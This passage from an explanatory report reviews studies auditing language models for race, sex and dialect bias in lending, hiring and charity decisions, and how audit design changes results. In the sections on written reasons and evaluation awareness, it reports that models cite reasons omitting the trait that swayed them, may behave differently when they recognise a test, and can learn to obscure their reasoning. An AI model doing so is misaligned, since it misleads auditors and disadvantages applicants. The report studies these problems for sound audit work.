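| Only a name suggesting race | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| Only a city with many or few Black residents | None detected | 0.06 |

The plain instruction worked better than the legal one, but it left a gap in interest rates that a lender checking only approvals would have missed. The instruction also may not work in other settings. In the Texas teaching audit, GPT-3.5's preferences persisted when the prompt told it to follow anti-discrimination guidelines.

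Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, doubt that instructions are enough, because instructions may hide a bias without removing it. They tested five models that anyone can download, using a much simpler prompt in which a Black or white man with a given credit score walks into a bank. Minority applicants got worse recommendations on average, but the direction of the bias could differ between questions. A model from the French company Mistral recommended higher rates for Black men with low credit scores but was also more confident about approving their loans. The researchers then adjusted the models' internal calculations, which reduced the racial gap by a third on average.

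Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Two studies from 2026 suggest that newer models behave differently, though neither exactly repeats the experiment by Bowen and colleagues.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or white people. The model approved 27.27 percent of the applications with white names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. It treated the two applicants differently in only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in ten. A gap of 1.3 points, which GPT-4 Turbo showed for names, would have put white names ahead by about 20 pairs instead of two, so the test was large enough to detect one. Two other models, from Meta and Alibaba, also showed no gap. *The Audit Decides the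 Verdict* likewise found no significant gap between names in hiring, lending or medical triage.

These results are reassuring about names, but they don't show what the models would do if the prompt stated race. Bowen and colleagues found the largest gap when prompts stated race.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 invented loan applications and found gaps in the opposite direction. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured women by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved ethnic minority applicants up to 6 points more often, and the smaller QwQ-32B favoured them by about 2 points. The paper reported only biases based on factors that the models seldom mentioned when explaining their decisions, so a model missing from these results may still be biased.

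Three models also had approval rates 2 to 5 points higher for applications showing that the applicant spoke good English. Fluency has little to do with whether someone can repay a loan, and it can be a proxy for national origin. A lender might therefore find no bias against foreign names in a model that still puts many immigrants at a disadvantage.

Nobody appears to have rerun the original experiment, with race stated, on a current model. The main results that Bowen and colleagues presented in January 2026 still came from GPT-4 Turbo.

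Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that lenders do not normally let a language model decide who gets a loan, and Bowen and colleagues do not expect banks to use an off-the-shelf model for this. But some firms have begun to use AI agents alongside human loan officers, according to *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well language models do this work. Even the best commercial model scored only 80.8 percent, and an applicant's non-English name affected whether models perceived the person as foreign. An agent with that bias might ask Ms Nguyen for proof of residence but not Ms Baker, even if a loan officer later treated their completed applications alike.

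## Can a language model's own explanations reveal its bias?

Auditors can't yet reliably detect a language model's bias by asking whether it is biased or by reading its written reasons for a decision. Models that reject stereotypes when asked about them have still relied on them in indirect tests, and models whose decisions depend partly on race or sex usually give other reasons. The audits of hiring, medicine and lending therefore changed one detail of a case and compared the answers. Researchers can reduce some biases by altering how a model represents race and sex internally, but they still have to test its decisions to see whether the change worked.

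### Asking about stereotypes

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 standard bias tests, and it did very well. In one type of question, they asked which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, had not worked hard enough to keep their job. The question did not give enough information to tell, and GPT-4 correctly said so 98 percent of the time.

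The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models an indirect test. They listed home words, such as "wedding", and work words, such as "office", in random order, and told the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the share of home words that went to Julia plus the share of work words that went to Ben, minus 1. It is 1 if Julia gets all seven home words and Ben gets all seven work words, and 0.29 if she gets three home words and he gets six work words. A model with no preference would score about zero.

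Given a list of words and a choice between "white" and "black" for each, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Across the eight models, the researchers found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

They also asked GPT-4 to make decisions. It wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. It also tended to recommend candidates with Black names for a secretary's job and candidates with white names for an executive's. The bias was weaker when the model gave a yes or no about one person, as in the later hiring audits. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, it mostly failed to identify any.

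The word test is weaker evidence than the decisions. It forces a choice, and "black" has unpleasant meanings unrelated to race. GPT-4's word scores helped predict its decisions, but the researchers had it do both tasks in the same prompt, so the first answer may have influenced the second. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) also objects to the name "implicit bias", which in psychology means an automatic reaction. The test is indirect, but that doesn't make the answers automatic.

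Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on models from 2024 and 2025, using 15 of the stereotypes. They ran it with and without reasoning, meaning text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The average scores were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
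| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

All four developers' models were still biased without reasoning. Reasoning sharply reduced the bias scores of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but hardly changed those of Google's and Meta's. The OpenAI difference is harder to attribute to reasoning than the others because the comparison uses two different models.

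The drop may mean that reasoning lets a model correct a stereotype, or only that it helps the model detect a sensitive subject. Apsel and Jones found no similar drop for neutral words such as "cause", which people associate with bad things because it so often appears beside them. The drop was greatest for the stereotype linking race with guilt, and absent for words about skin tone, such as "dark" and "light", which have many harmless uses. These results fit the second explanation. Models easily recognise obvious bias tests, so a low score on this one is weak evidence of low bias in decisions that don't look like tests.

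Models' answers to direct and indirect questions also differ for other social groups. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but when asked indirectly, they in most cases paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

### Judging people by dialect

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared how 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, described Black people with how they judged someone who writes in this dialect. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into standard American English. One began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". They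 put each version into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says this tends to be", and measured the probability the model gave to words such as "intelligent" and "lazy" coming next.

When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked directly about African Americans, the words they associated most strongly with the group were all positive, such as "brilliant". But their strongest associations with African American English were all negative, and more negative than the stereotypes of African Americans that Americans had reported in a series of studies going back to 1933.

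The dialect also affected decisions. The models matched its speakers with jobs such as cook and guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor and economist. In invented trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the time if the text was in the dialect and 62.1 percent if it was in standard English. In invented cases where the defendant was guilty of murder, they sentenced users of the dialect to death 27.7 percent of the time and users of standard English 22.8 percent.

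These figures show that dialect alone can change a model's answer, but they do not estimate what would happen to real defendants, because no court decides a case on one tweet. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

Post-training seems to have changed only the stated views. When asked directly about Black people, GPT-3 gave words that averaged 0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2. The average rose to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on people's judgements of its answers. The words associated with the dialect barely changed, averaging about −1.1 for GPT-3 and −1.0 for GPT-3.5. An auditor who only asked for the model's opinion of Black people would have concluded that training had removed the bias.

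Newer models still give the dialect lower ratings. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated texts in African American English as less professional and their writers as less educated and less hireable. The difference in hireability was statistically significant for 14 of the models. The ratings for professional tone may partly reflect how employers would react to informal writing. The ratings for hireability are harder to justify, at least for jobs that involve little formal writing.

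In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had three models rate the same kind of paired tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gaps between dialects were mostly small or moderate when the models rated one tweet at a time, and larger when they rated both together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about 52 percent. Naming the dialect in the prompt often made the gap larger still. The researchers present this as contradicting Hofmann's team, but both findings can be true because Hofmann's team asked about Black people, not a named dialect.

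The evidence on housing is weaker. Abdullah and Orji (2026) found in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* that ten freely downloadable models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words about tenants, neighbours and roommates. The average effects were only modestly larger than those from changing a trivial detail, such as whether someone liked red or blue. The models gave both "loud" and "quiet" a higher probability when describing a roommate who wrote in Pidgin, which suggests difficulty processing the dialect as much as a stereotype. The study measured word probabilities and did not have the models choose a tenant.

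A model that favours Black names can still disadvantage some Black applicants because of how they write. Most hiring audits change only the name on an application, not its wording, so they would miss this.

### Written reasons that leave out race and sex

An auditor might hope to find a model's bias in the reasoning it writes out before it decides. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this on hiring decisions. They gave models real résumés from the information technology sector, changed the names and other signs of race and sex, and asked whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

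With a simple prompt, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 percentage points to 11 in favour of Black applicants. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the employer was Meta. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points. They always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, though the gaps by sex were generally smaller.

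Meta's description included phrases about welcoming "people from all backgrounds", which might have led the models to favour some groups, but removing all such phrases left the gaps about the same size. Making the commercial models write an explanation before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. An employer who tested a prompt without that instruction could add it later and bring the bias back.

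Wherever the commercial models showed a significant gap, Karvonen and Marks searched their written reasons for mentions of race or sex. They searched by keyword and had GPT-4o read the text, and found none. They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The model selected Black applicants and women for interview 10 to 11 points more often, and for 63 résumés its decision changed when the applicant's race or sex did. Neither trait ever appeared as a factor in the reasoning. A few of the 63 changes could be random variation, but that would not explain why the changes favoured the same groups.

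A model's stated reasons can be true and still mislead. Most applications have strengths and weaknesses, and a model can truthfully cite either. In one loan test, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same application twice, changing only a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one version, citing debts that were too high relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Among the answers where the decision changed, only 12.4 percent cited religion as a reason.

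A lender who repeated the model's explanation to a rejected applicant would be giving a plausible account that left out the factor that made the difference. The explanation does not have to include everything that affected the answer, and neither study shows that the model deliberately hid anything.

### Searching for influences that models don't mention

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such influences. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes details that might matter, such as sex, fluency in Spanish or a formal writing style. The program then rewrites hundreds or thousands of applications in two versions, one that strengthens the detail and one that removes it, and the model under test decides on both. The program counts how often the decision changed in each direction and applies the same statistical test that Gao and colleagues used for names. It discards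 any detail that the model cited as a reason in more than 30 percent of the answers where the decision changed, which leaves a list of influences that the model seldom mentions.

In hiring, the method found that five of seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, mostly by about 3 to 5 points, without mentioning these preferences. It also found influences that people had not thought to test. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, favoured applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 points, although the job advert mentioned no language. In lending, two of Google's Gemma models approved formally written applications 3 to 4 points more often.

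To check the method, the researchers gave a Gemma model hidden instructions to favour or penalise a particular trait without mentioning it. The search found 34 of 40 such planted biases and always got the direction right. When the instructions told the model to state the bias openly, the search correctly left it off the list every time.

The search can find only influences that the model proposes, and rewriting an application can change more than intended. A quality check removed 42 percent of the proposed details for this reason, but it may have missed others. For about a third of the reported influences, the range of plausible sizes included zero, so some may be false alarms. Arcuschin and colleagues also leave people to decide whether an influence is unfair. Fluency in Spanish, for example, would be a good reason to hire someone for a helpline in Madrid.

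Models differ in how often they mention details that may influence their decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, mentioned one detail related to race in 67.5 percent of its answers, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In university admissions, Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour, but in lending it called such details irrelevant. The search counts even a denial as a mention, so it can pass over a detail that influenced Grok because Grok mentioned it. Of the 30 influences the search found in other models, it dropped 10 for Grok because Grok mentioned them and 17 because they had no significant effect.

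### Editing how a model represents race and sex

Since instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models themselves. At each layer, a model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers. The researchers ran invented scenarios through the model and averaged these lists separately for the Black people and the white people in them. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction that roughly represents race. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

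They then moved every representation to the midpoint along each direction:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

In this formula, *v* is the original list of numbers, *u* is the direction, *v*·*u* is how far along that direction the text lies, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose white applicants average 2 on the race direction and Black applicants average 6, so the midpoint is 4. The edit moves an application at 5.5 to 4, and does the same to one at 2.5. Numbers unrelated to the direction stay the same. The researchers made this change at every layer, for every piece of text the model processed.

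In the realistic hiring tests, the edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. It also reduced the gap when the résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni group. Before the edit, models favoured members of groups at Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over members of groups at Georgetown and Emory. A college can suggest many things besides race, but the edit was built to neutralise race, so race was probably part of the cause.

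The cost varied by model. These are scores on a broad multiple-choice exam:

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

A simpler version of the edit, which set the position on each direction to zero, badly damaged the Gemma 3 models. In settings that had shown no bias, the final version changed the share of applicants accepted by at most 1.8 percentage points. Neither measure shows whether an edited model still picks the best applicants.

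The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a company that rents GPT or Claude can't use it without the developer's help. The study covered only Black and white applicants and men and women. Extending it to disability could do harm, because an employer may need to know about a disability to make adjustments for it. In lending, Cook and Kazinnik's edits left most of the racial gap in place. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies a related technique to dialect in six models, all of which had favored standard English even when continuing a text in the dialect.

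### Could reading a model replace testing it?

A reliable way to read a model's reasoning or internal states might reveal biases that nobody thought to test for, and explain why a particular applicant was rejected. A paired audit cannot do either, because it tests only the details that somebody thought to change and gives an average over many cases. Wang and colleagues have already traced part of the disability penalty inside a model.

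Written reasoning may also be more informative on harder tasks. Karvonen and Marks point out that a model can judge a résumé without working through any steps, and then write reasons that fit. A model that has to add up an applicant's income from a dozen documents may need to write out the steps to reach the answer, and an auditor could then see it leave out a foreign salary. But Arcuschin and colleagues note that even necessary reasoning can omit something that affected the result. In their loan test, QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, mentioned possible influences about as often as a related model without that training.

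For a method of reading models to replace outside tests, people using it would have to find biases that others had planted, without knowing what the biases were or whether there were any. Some of the planted biases should come from training, since hidden instructions may be easier to detect. The method would have to work on models and traits not used to build it. It would also need to raise few false alarms, because a model can represent an applicant's race without using it in the decision. Finally, it would have to keep working once developers relied on it. Training a model until its reasoning looks fair may leave its decisions unchanged, and Arcuschin and colleagues cite research showing that models can learn to obscure how they reach an answer.

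No method described here has passed such a test. The search that caught 34 of 40 planted biases changed applications and compared decisions, which is itself an outside test. Karvonen and Marks likewise knew from the smaller gap in interview rates that their edit had worked.

For now, the methods are more useful together. Suppose a lender uses a model that it can run and edit itself. An automated search suggests that formal writing raises an applicant's chances by 4 points. The lender's staff decide that writing style has nothing to do with repaying a loan, and they add details the search missed, such as dialect and disability. They run paired tests on all of these with the lender's real prompt and read the model's reasoning wherever a decision changes. Reasoning that cites the detail gives them a quick lead, but reasoning that omits it doesn't show whether the detail mattered. They then edit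 the model to reduce the effect of writing style, repeat the paired tests, and check that the model still distinguishes borrowers who repaid from those who did not.

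## Why do audits of language models disagree?

Audits of language models disagree partly because their results depend on the design of the test as well as the model. An auditor has to decide whether to ask for a score or a choice, how to signal race or sex, what order to list people in and how many cases to run. Any of these decisions can create a gap between groups, hide one or reverse it. For example, the large hiring audits reached different conclusions about GPT-3.5, but they used different applications, names and prompts, so nobody can tell from their results which difference mattered. Two studies from 2026 tested the effect of format by giving the same models the same cases in several formats. The first found that the format could reverse the direction of bias. The second looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medicine and did not find it.

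### Appeals for charity

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or the cost of education. Lukk wrote the requests by hand, modelled them on real appeals from the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, and used names to suggest the claimant's race and sex. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among several people.

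The models favoured minority claimants when they rated one request at a time. Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones, equivalent to an extra point on one request in 11, and Asian claimants scored 0.05 points higher. But when the same models ranked requests side by side, they put Asian claimants 0.067 places below white ones, equivalent to one place lower in about one ranking in 15. An auditor who used only ratings would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about Asian claimants from one who used only rankings.

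The models divided the money differently depending on how obvious the test was. In the transparent version, the appeals were identical except for the names, and the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. In the disguised version, the appeals also described different situations, and Lukk rotated the names so that no group had better stories on average. The typical model split the money equally in only 2 percent of the tests of race, and the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121.

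Part of that rise may be noise. The average leaves out which group did better, so chance differences between groups add to it instead of cancelling out, and those differences can be larger once a model stops splitting the money equally. Both gaps were also small compared with the effect of what caused the hardship. People whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people who had caused it themselves, for example by quitting a job.

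### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

In September 2026 Siddharth Vohra and Manikandan Ravikiran published *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which tested whether the reversal also happens in decisions that regulators watch. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 invented files for each of three tasks (hiring, lending and emergency triage) and tested each file with 40 different names.

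The models judged the files in three formats. They rated an application's priority from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no on whether to shortlist, approve or escalate it, and ranked four applications with ties allowed. The rankings came in four versions:

| Version | What differed among the four applications | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Only the name, with one from each racial group | Repeats the usual paired audit |
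| Irrelevant detail | Only a hobby or a neighbourhood | Shows how models treat identical files when race is not involved |
| Disguised | The name and the quality of the application | Hides the test |
| Placebo | The quality of the application, with all the names from one group | Shows how large a gap chance produces |

In the disguised version, every racial group appeared equally often at each level of file quality and in each position on the list, so neither better files nor earlier positions could explain a consistent gap between groups.

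The researchers planned 36 comparisons in advance. In each task and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men. None of the gaps was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the reversal did not appear.

That result could mean that the models were unbiased or that the test was not sensitive enough to detect bias. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis found them. It recovered 96 percent of the largest gap and 76 percent of a gap half that size, but it could not distinguish the two smallest gaps from zero. The ranking penalty that Lukk reported was about as small as those two. The researchers also did not measure whether the models took the names as signs of race, and the planted gaps do not show this because they test only the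 statistics.

A more useful check was to calculate how large a gap the test could have missed. After adding 3,000 hiring rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty of more than 0.052 places for Black applicants compared with white ones. That limit is below the 0.067-place penalty in the charity study, although that penalty fell on Asian claimants. The ranking tests could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage. A penalty as large as the charity study's could exist in either, and these tests would probably miss it.

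The ratings are consistent with a small bias in the other direction. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white ones in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, about half the advantage that Lukk found. Either gap would have been significant if it had been the only one tested, and Vohra and Ravikiran accept that a reader could see a small, consistent advantage. The safest conclusion is that names had little, rather than no, effect on these five models in these tests.

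Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's own appeals on their five models. The gaps went in the same directions as before but were too imprecise to count as a replication. They suspect that something in the charity appeals produced the reversal, and that forcing models to rank without ties may have contributed.

### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model treats people more equally when it recognises a bias test, an audit will understate its bias in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests and asked what the request was for. In one version of the question, the model chose from a list of purposes that included a fairness test. In the other, it answered in its own words. The models identified a fairness or bias test this often:

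| Ranking | Chose from a list | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 100% | 89% |
| Irrelevant detail | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo | 74% | 5% |

The models nearly always recognised the transparent tests. But the list seems to have prompted that answer, because the models also chose "fairness test" for 74 percent of the placebo rankings, which compared no racial groups. An auditor who used only the list would have wrongly concluded that the disguise had failed.

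Recognition does not prove that a model hid a preference. In the transparent rankings, the models gave all four applicants the same rank every time, and did the same when only a hobby differed. Equal ranks are the right answer for identical files, so these rankings could not have revealed a preference in either case. In the charity study, models almost never split the money equally when only the cause of the hardship differed, which Lukk took as a sign that they treat race and sex specially. A hobby is a better comparison, because the cause of someone's hardship may be a reason to give them more or less money.

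Mentioning a test can change a model's answers. In *Value Leakage* (2026), adding a sentence telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced their bias. That bias came from the models' own values, however, and did not concern groups of people.

*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that making a prompt look more like a test changes how much gender bias a model shows. Its explanation is that common bias tests look different from most training text, so a model may have learned to answer them differently without recognising them as tests. Whether or not the model recognises the test, a good result on an obvious one is weak evidence about how the model treats ordinary applications.

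### Order and forced choices

In the disguised rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first-listed candidate gained 0.11 places on average, or about one place in every nine rankings. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest gap between groups. Order mattered about as much as race or sex, though the estimates were too imprecise to show that it mattered more.

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place. The models chose the person listed first 57.2 percent of the time and the woman 56.4 percent of the time. When the outcome was harmful, such as a layoff or an eviction, they chose the man 51.3 percent of the time, and order had little or no effect. An audit of how models decide promotions is therefore poor evidence of how they decide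 layoffs.

A model's preference for the first candidate listed can look like bias against a group. Suppose a model ignores sex but picks the first candidate 57 percent of the time. If the auditor lists the woman first in every pair, the model will seem to favour women by 57 to 43. Listing the woman first in only half the pairs cancels out the preference.

Forbidding ties can also produce a false result. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine models on 620 invented résumés for jobs in Sydney. The résumés differed only in a section on community work and interests, which could suggest an Anglo, Chinese, Indian, Vietnamese or First Nations background. When the models had to choose one of two candidates, the impact ratio relative to Anglo applicants was 0.39, which would be a severe failure of the four-fifths rule. But the models were mostly choosing whichever candidate came first.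 When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine called at least 94 percent of the pairs equal, and the apparent gap disappeared.

An employer with one vacancy has to choose one candidate, so a test that forces the model to choose may still be the right one for a tool that picks a winner. The auditor then has to balance the order in which the candidates appear and report how often the model would have rated them equal if ties were allowed.

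### Different signs of the same group

If the Black names on an auditor's list tend to belong to people from poorer families than the white names, the audit cannot separate bias against Black applicants from bias against poorer ones. Using many names helps only if the two groups of names are balanced overall in family background.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared the effects of signalling a user's race with a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation or an outright statement such as "User is a Black male". In 14.8 million prompts, users asked three models for advice about health, pay or the law. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals produced racial gaps in opposite directions, by more than chance would explain. An auditor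 who used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of the signals about a third of the time.

One reason is that models often fail to infer race from the signals an audit uses. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 correctly identified 99.3 percent of Black users who stated their race, but only 8.6 to 35.6 percent from a first name, depending on the list of names. Models did much better in the Texas teaching audit, which also changed pronouns and similar signs. An audit that changes only names may therefore find no difference just because the model did not infer the applicant's race. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their hiring audit by stating race, sex and disability explicitly, but few real applications do that.

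A signal can also change more than the apparent race of the user. Translating a request into another dialect changes its grammar and vocabulary, and Tonneau and colleagues found that a prompt's reading difficulty helped predict the answer in all nine combinations. So some of the gap may be due to the writing rather than the user's apparent race. Someone who writes in the dialect gets the worse answer either way, but the remedy may depend on the cause.

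Audits that remove names also disagree. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés signalled ethnicity and sex through languages, hobbies and volunteering, and the models tended to favour those associated with Chinese and white men over those associated with Malay and Indian women. Chen and Xiao used résumés that all listed the same language and found almost no effect on scores. Any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

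The languages may explain part of this disagreement, and the way the researchers counted may explain part too. Tan and colleagues recorded how often each group's résumés got the highest score for a job. If one résumé scores 88 and an otherwise identical one scores 87, only the first counts as a success. Tiny differences in scores can therefore produce a large gap between groups, as they would if an employer interviewed only the top scorers.

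### Prompts, invented files and reasoning

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a July preprint, tried to provoke bias in three models scoring résumés. It first confirmed that the models could distinguish better candidates from worse ones, because a model that gives everyone the same score will look fair. It then used weaker candidates, a more casual prompt and language about cultural fit. Bias by race and sex stayed very small throughout, although the one open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download, reacted to a few explicit signs of minority status.

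Kitahara and Yamaguchi produced larger gaps by using language about cultural fit, and Karvonen and Marks did so by using realistic details about an employer. These experiments used different models and files from the preprint's, so they do not refute it.

Auditors also have to choose how to lay out the possible answers. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) describes ten interchangeable ways to display them. Its experiments omitted the list of answers because that requires no choice of layout.

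Invented files can also skew an audit's results. *Minimal But Conditional* found a preference for candidates who seemed more experienced. This could have been mistaken for age bias, but most of it came from how the résumés had been constructed. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns that a language model asked to change the signs of race in a résumé may also change how qualified the person seems. If the same model then scores the résumés, its tendency to rate its own writing higher may also affect the result. The paper recommends writing the résumés with one model and scoring them with another from a different family.

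Rozado used language models, including some of those he tested, to write his documents. He presented each document both as a man's and as a woman's, so a model's preference for its own writing should not have favoured either sex. But he acknowledges that real men and women may describe themselves differently, which invented documents can miss.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false bias. When they reworded the instructions for rating job applications, Black applicants' scores seemed to fall by 0.32 points relative to white applicants'. This happened because they had mistakenly put Black names on weaker applications in that part of the test. Among comparable applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

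Finally, audits often switch reasoning off, which makes them cheaper and their results easier to repeat. Gao and colleagues did so for the GPT-5 models in their hiring audit, and Vohra and Ravikiran did so wherever they could. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran two models with reasoning on, the advantage for Black applicants in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, though the estimates were imprecise. Apsel and Jones also found that reasoning sharply reduced stereotyped word associations in some models but not in others.

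Asking for a short explanation before the answer is less promising. When Tan and colleagues did this, the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups shrank in some models and grew in others, and on average it grew slightly. An audit should therefore use the same setting as the product.

### How many pairs an audit needs

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of applications, and the model gives the two applicants different answers in 7 percent of them. Only those 70 pairs can show bias. If the gap between the groups is one percentage point, the model favors one group in 40 of those pairs and the other in 30. Chance alone would usually favor each group in between 27 and 43 pairs, so the auditor can't distinguish this bias from luck.

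With 10,000 pairs, the same gap gives one group 400 wins and the other 300. Without bias, each group would nearly always win between 324 and 376, so the bias is now clear.

In general, if *d* is the share of pairs with different answers and *g* is the gap, the number of pairs needed is about:

*N* = 7.85 × *d* ÷ *g*²

The 7.85 comes from the common conventions of accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. The results Gao and colleagues published show that the share *d* varies greatly between models.

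| Model | Pairs with different answers | Pairs needed to detect a 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.3% | About 1,800 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.4% | About 5,800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.2% | About 11,900 |

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of pairs needed. An audit of 200 pairs will usually miss a one-point gap in any of these models, so its finding of "no significant bias" is very weak evidence that there is none. Comparing unrelated applicants requires even larger samples. If half of all applicants pass, detecting a one-point gap takes about 39,000 people in each group. This is one reason the impact ratios in the Texas teaching audit were too imprecise to support firm conclusions, as Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* points out.

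The formula assumes that every pair is new, but reusing a few files many times gives less information than using new files each time. The main tests by Vohra and Ravikiran used only 36 files, so the results might not hold for other kinds of applicant, however many names the researchers tried.

Running many comparisons creates the opposite risk, of finding bias where there is none. If an auditor makes 36 independent comparisons of an unbiased model, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84 percent. An auditor who reports only the significant result will seem to have found discrimination.

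The usual remedy for chance findings is to demand stronger evidence for each comparison. When Gao and colleagues corrected for having tested 14 models, the apparent preferences of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast for Black names were no longer statistically significant. But stricter standards also make small real gaps easier to miss, so an auditor should publish every estimate with its margin of error, including those that were not significant.

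### What a credible audit contains

A credible audit tests the product as the employer or lender uses it, with the same model version, prompt, pass mark and reasoning setting. If the product ranks people, the audit has to rank them too. The auditor chooses the main comparison before seeing any results. Otherwise, someone who tries three formats and four signals can pick the combination that gives the answer they prefer.

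The files should include real applications where privacy allows, and every group should get the same files in the same positions equally often. The auditor should use several signs of group membership, check that the model detects them, and disguise some comparisons.

Auditors also need to check the audit itself. Repeating identical prompts shows how often answers change by chance, and a placebo comparison shows how large a gap the method produces when there is no difference between groups. Adding clearly stronger and weaker candidates shows whether the model's answers depend on candidate quality at all. Planting a bias shows whether the analysis would detect a real one, and is most useful when the planted bias is as small as the one the auditor is looking for.

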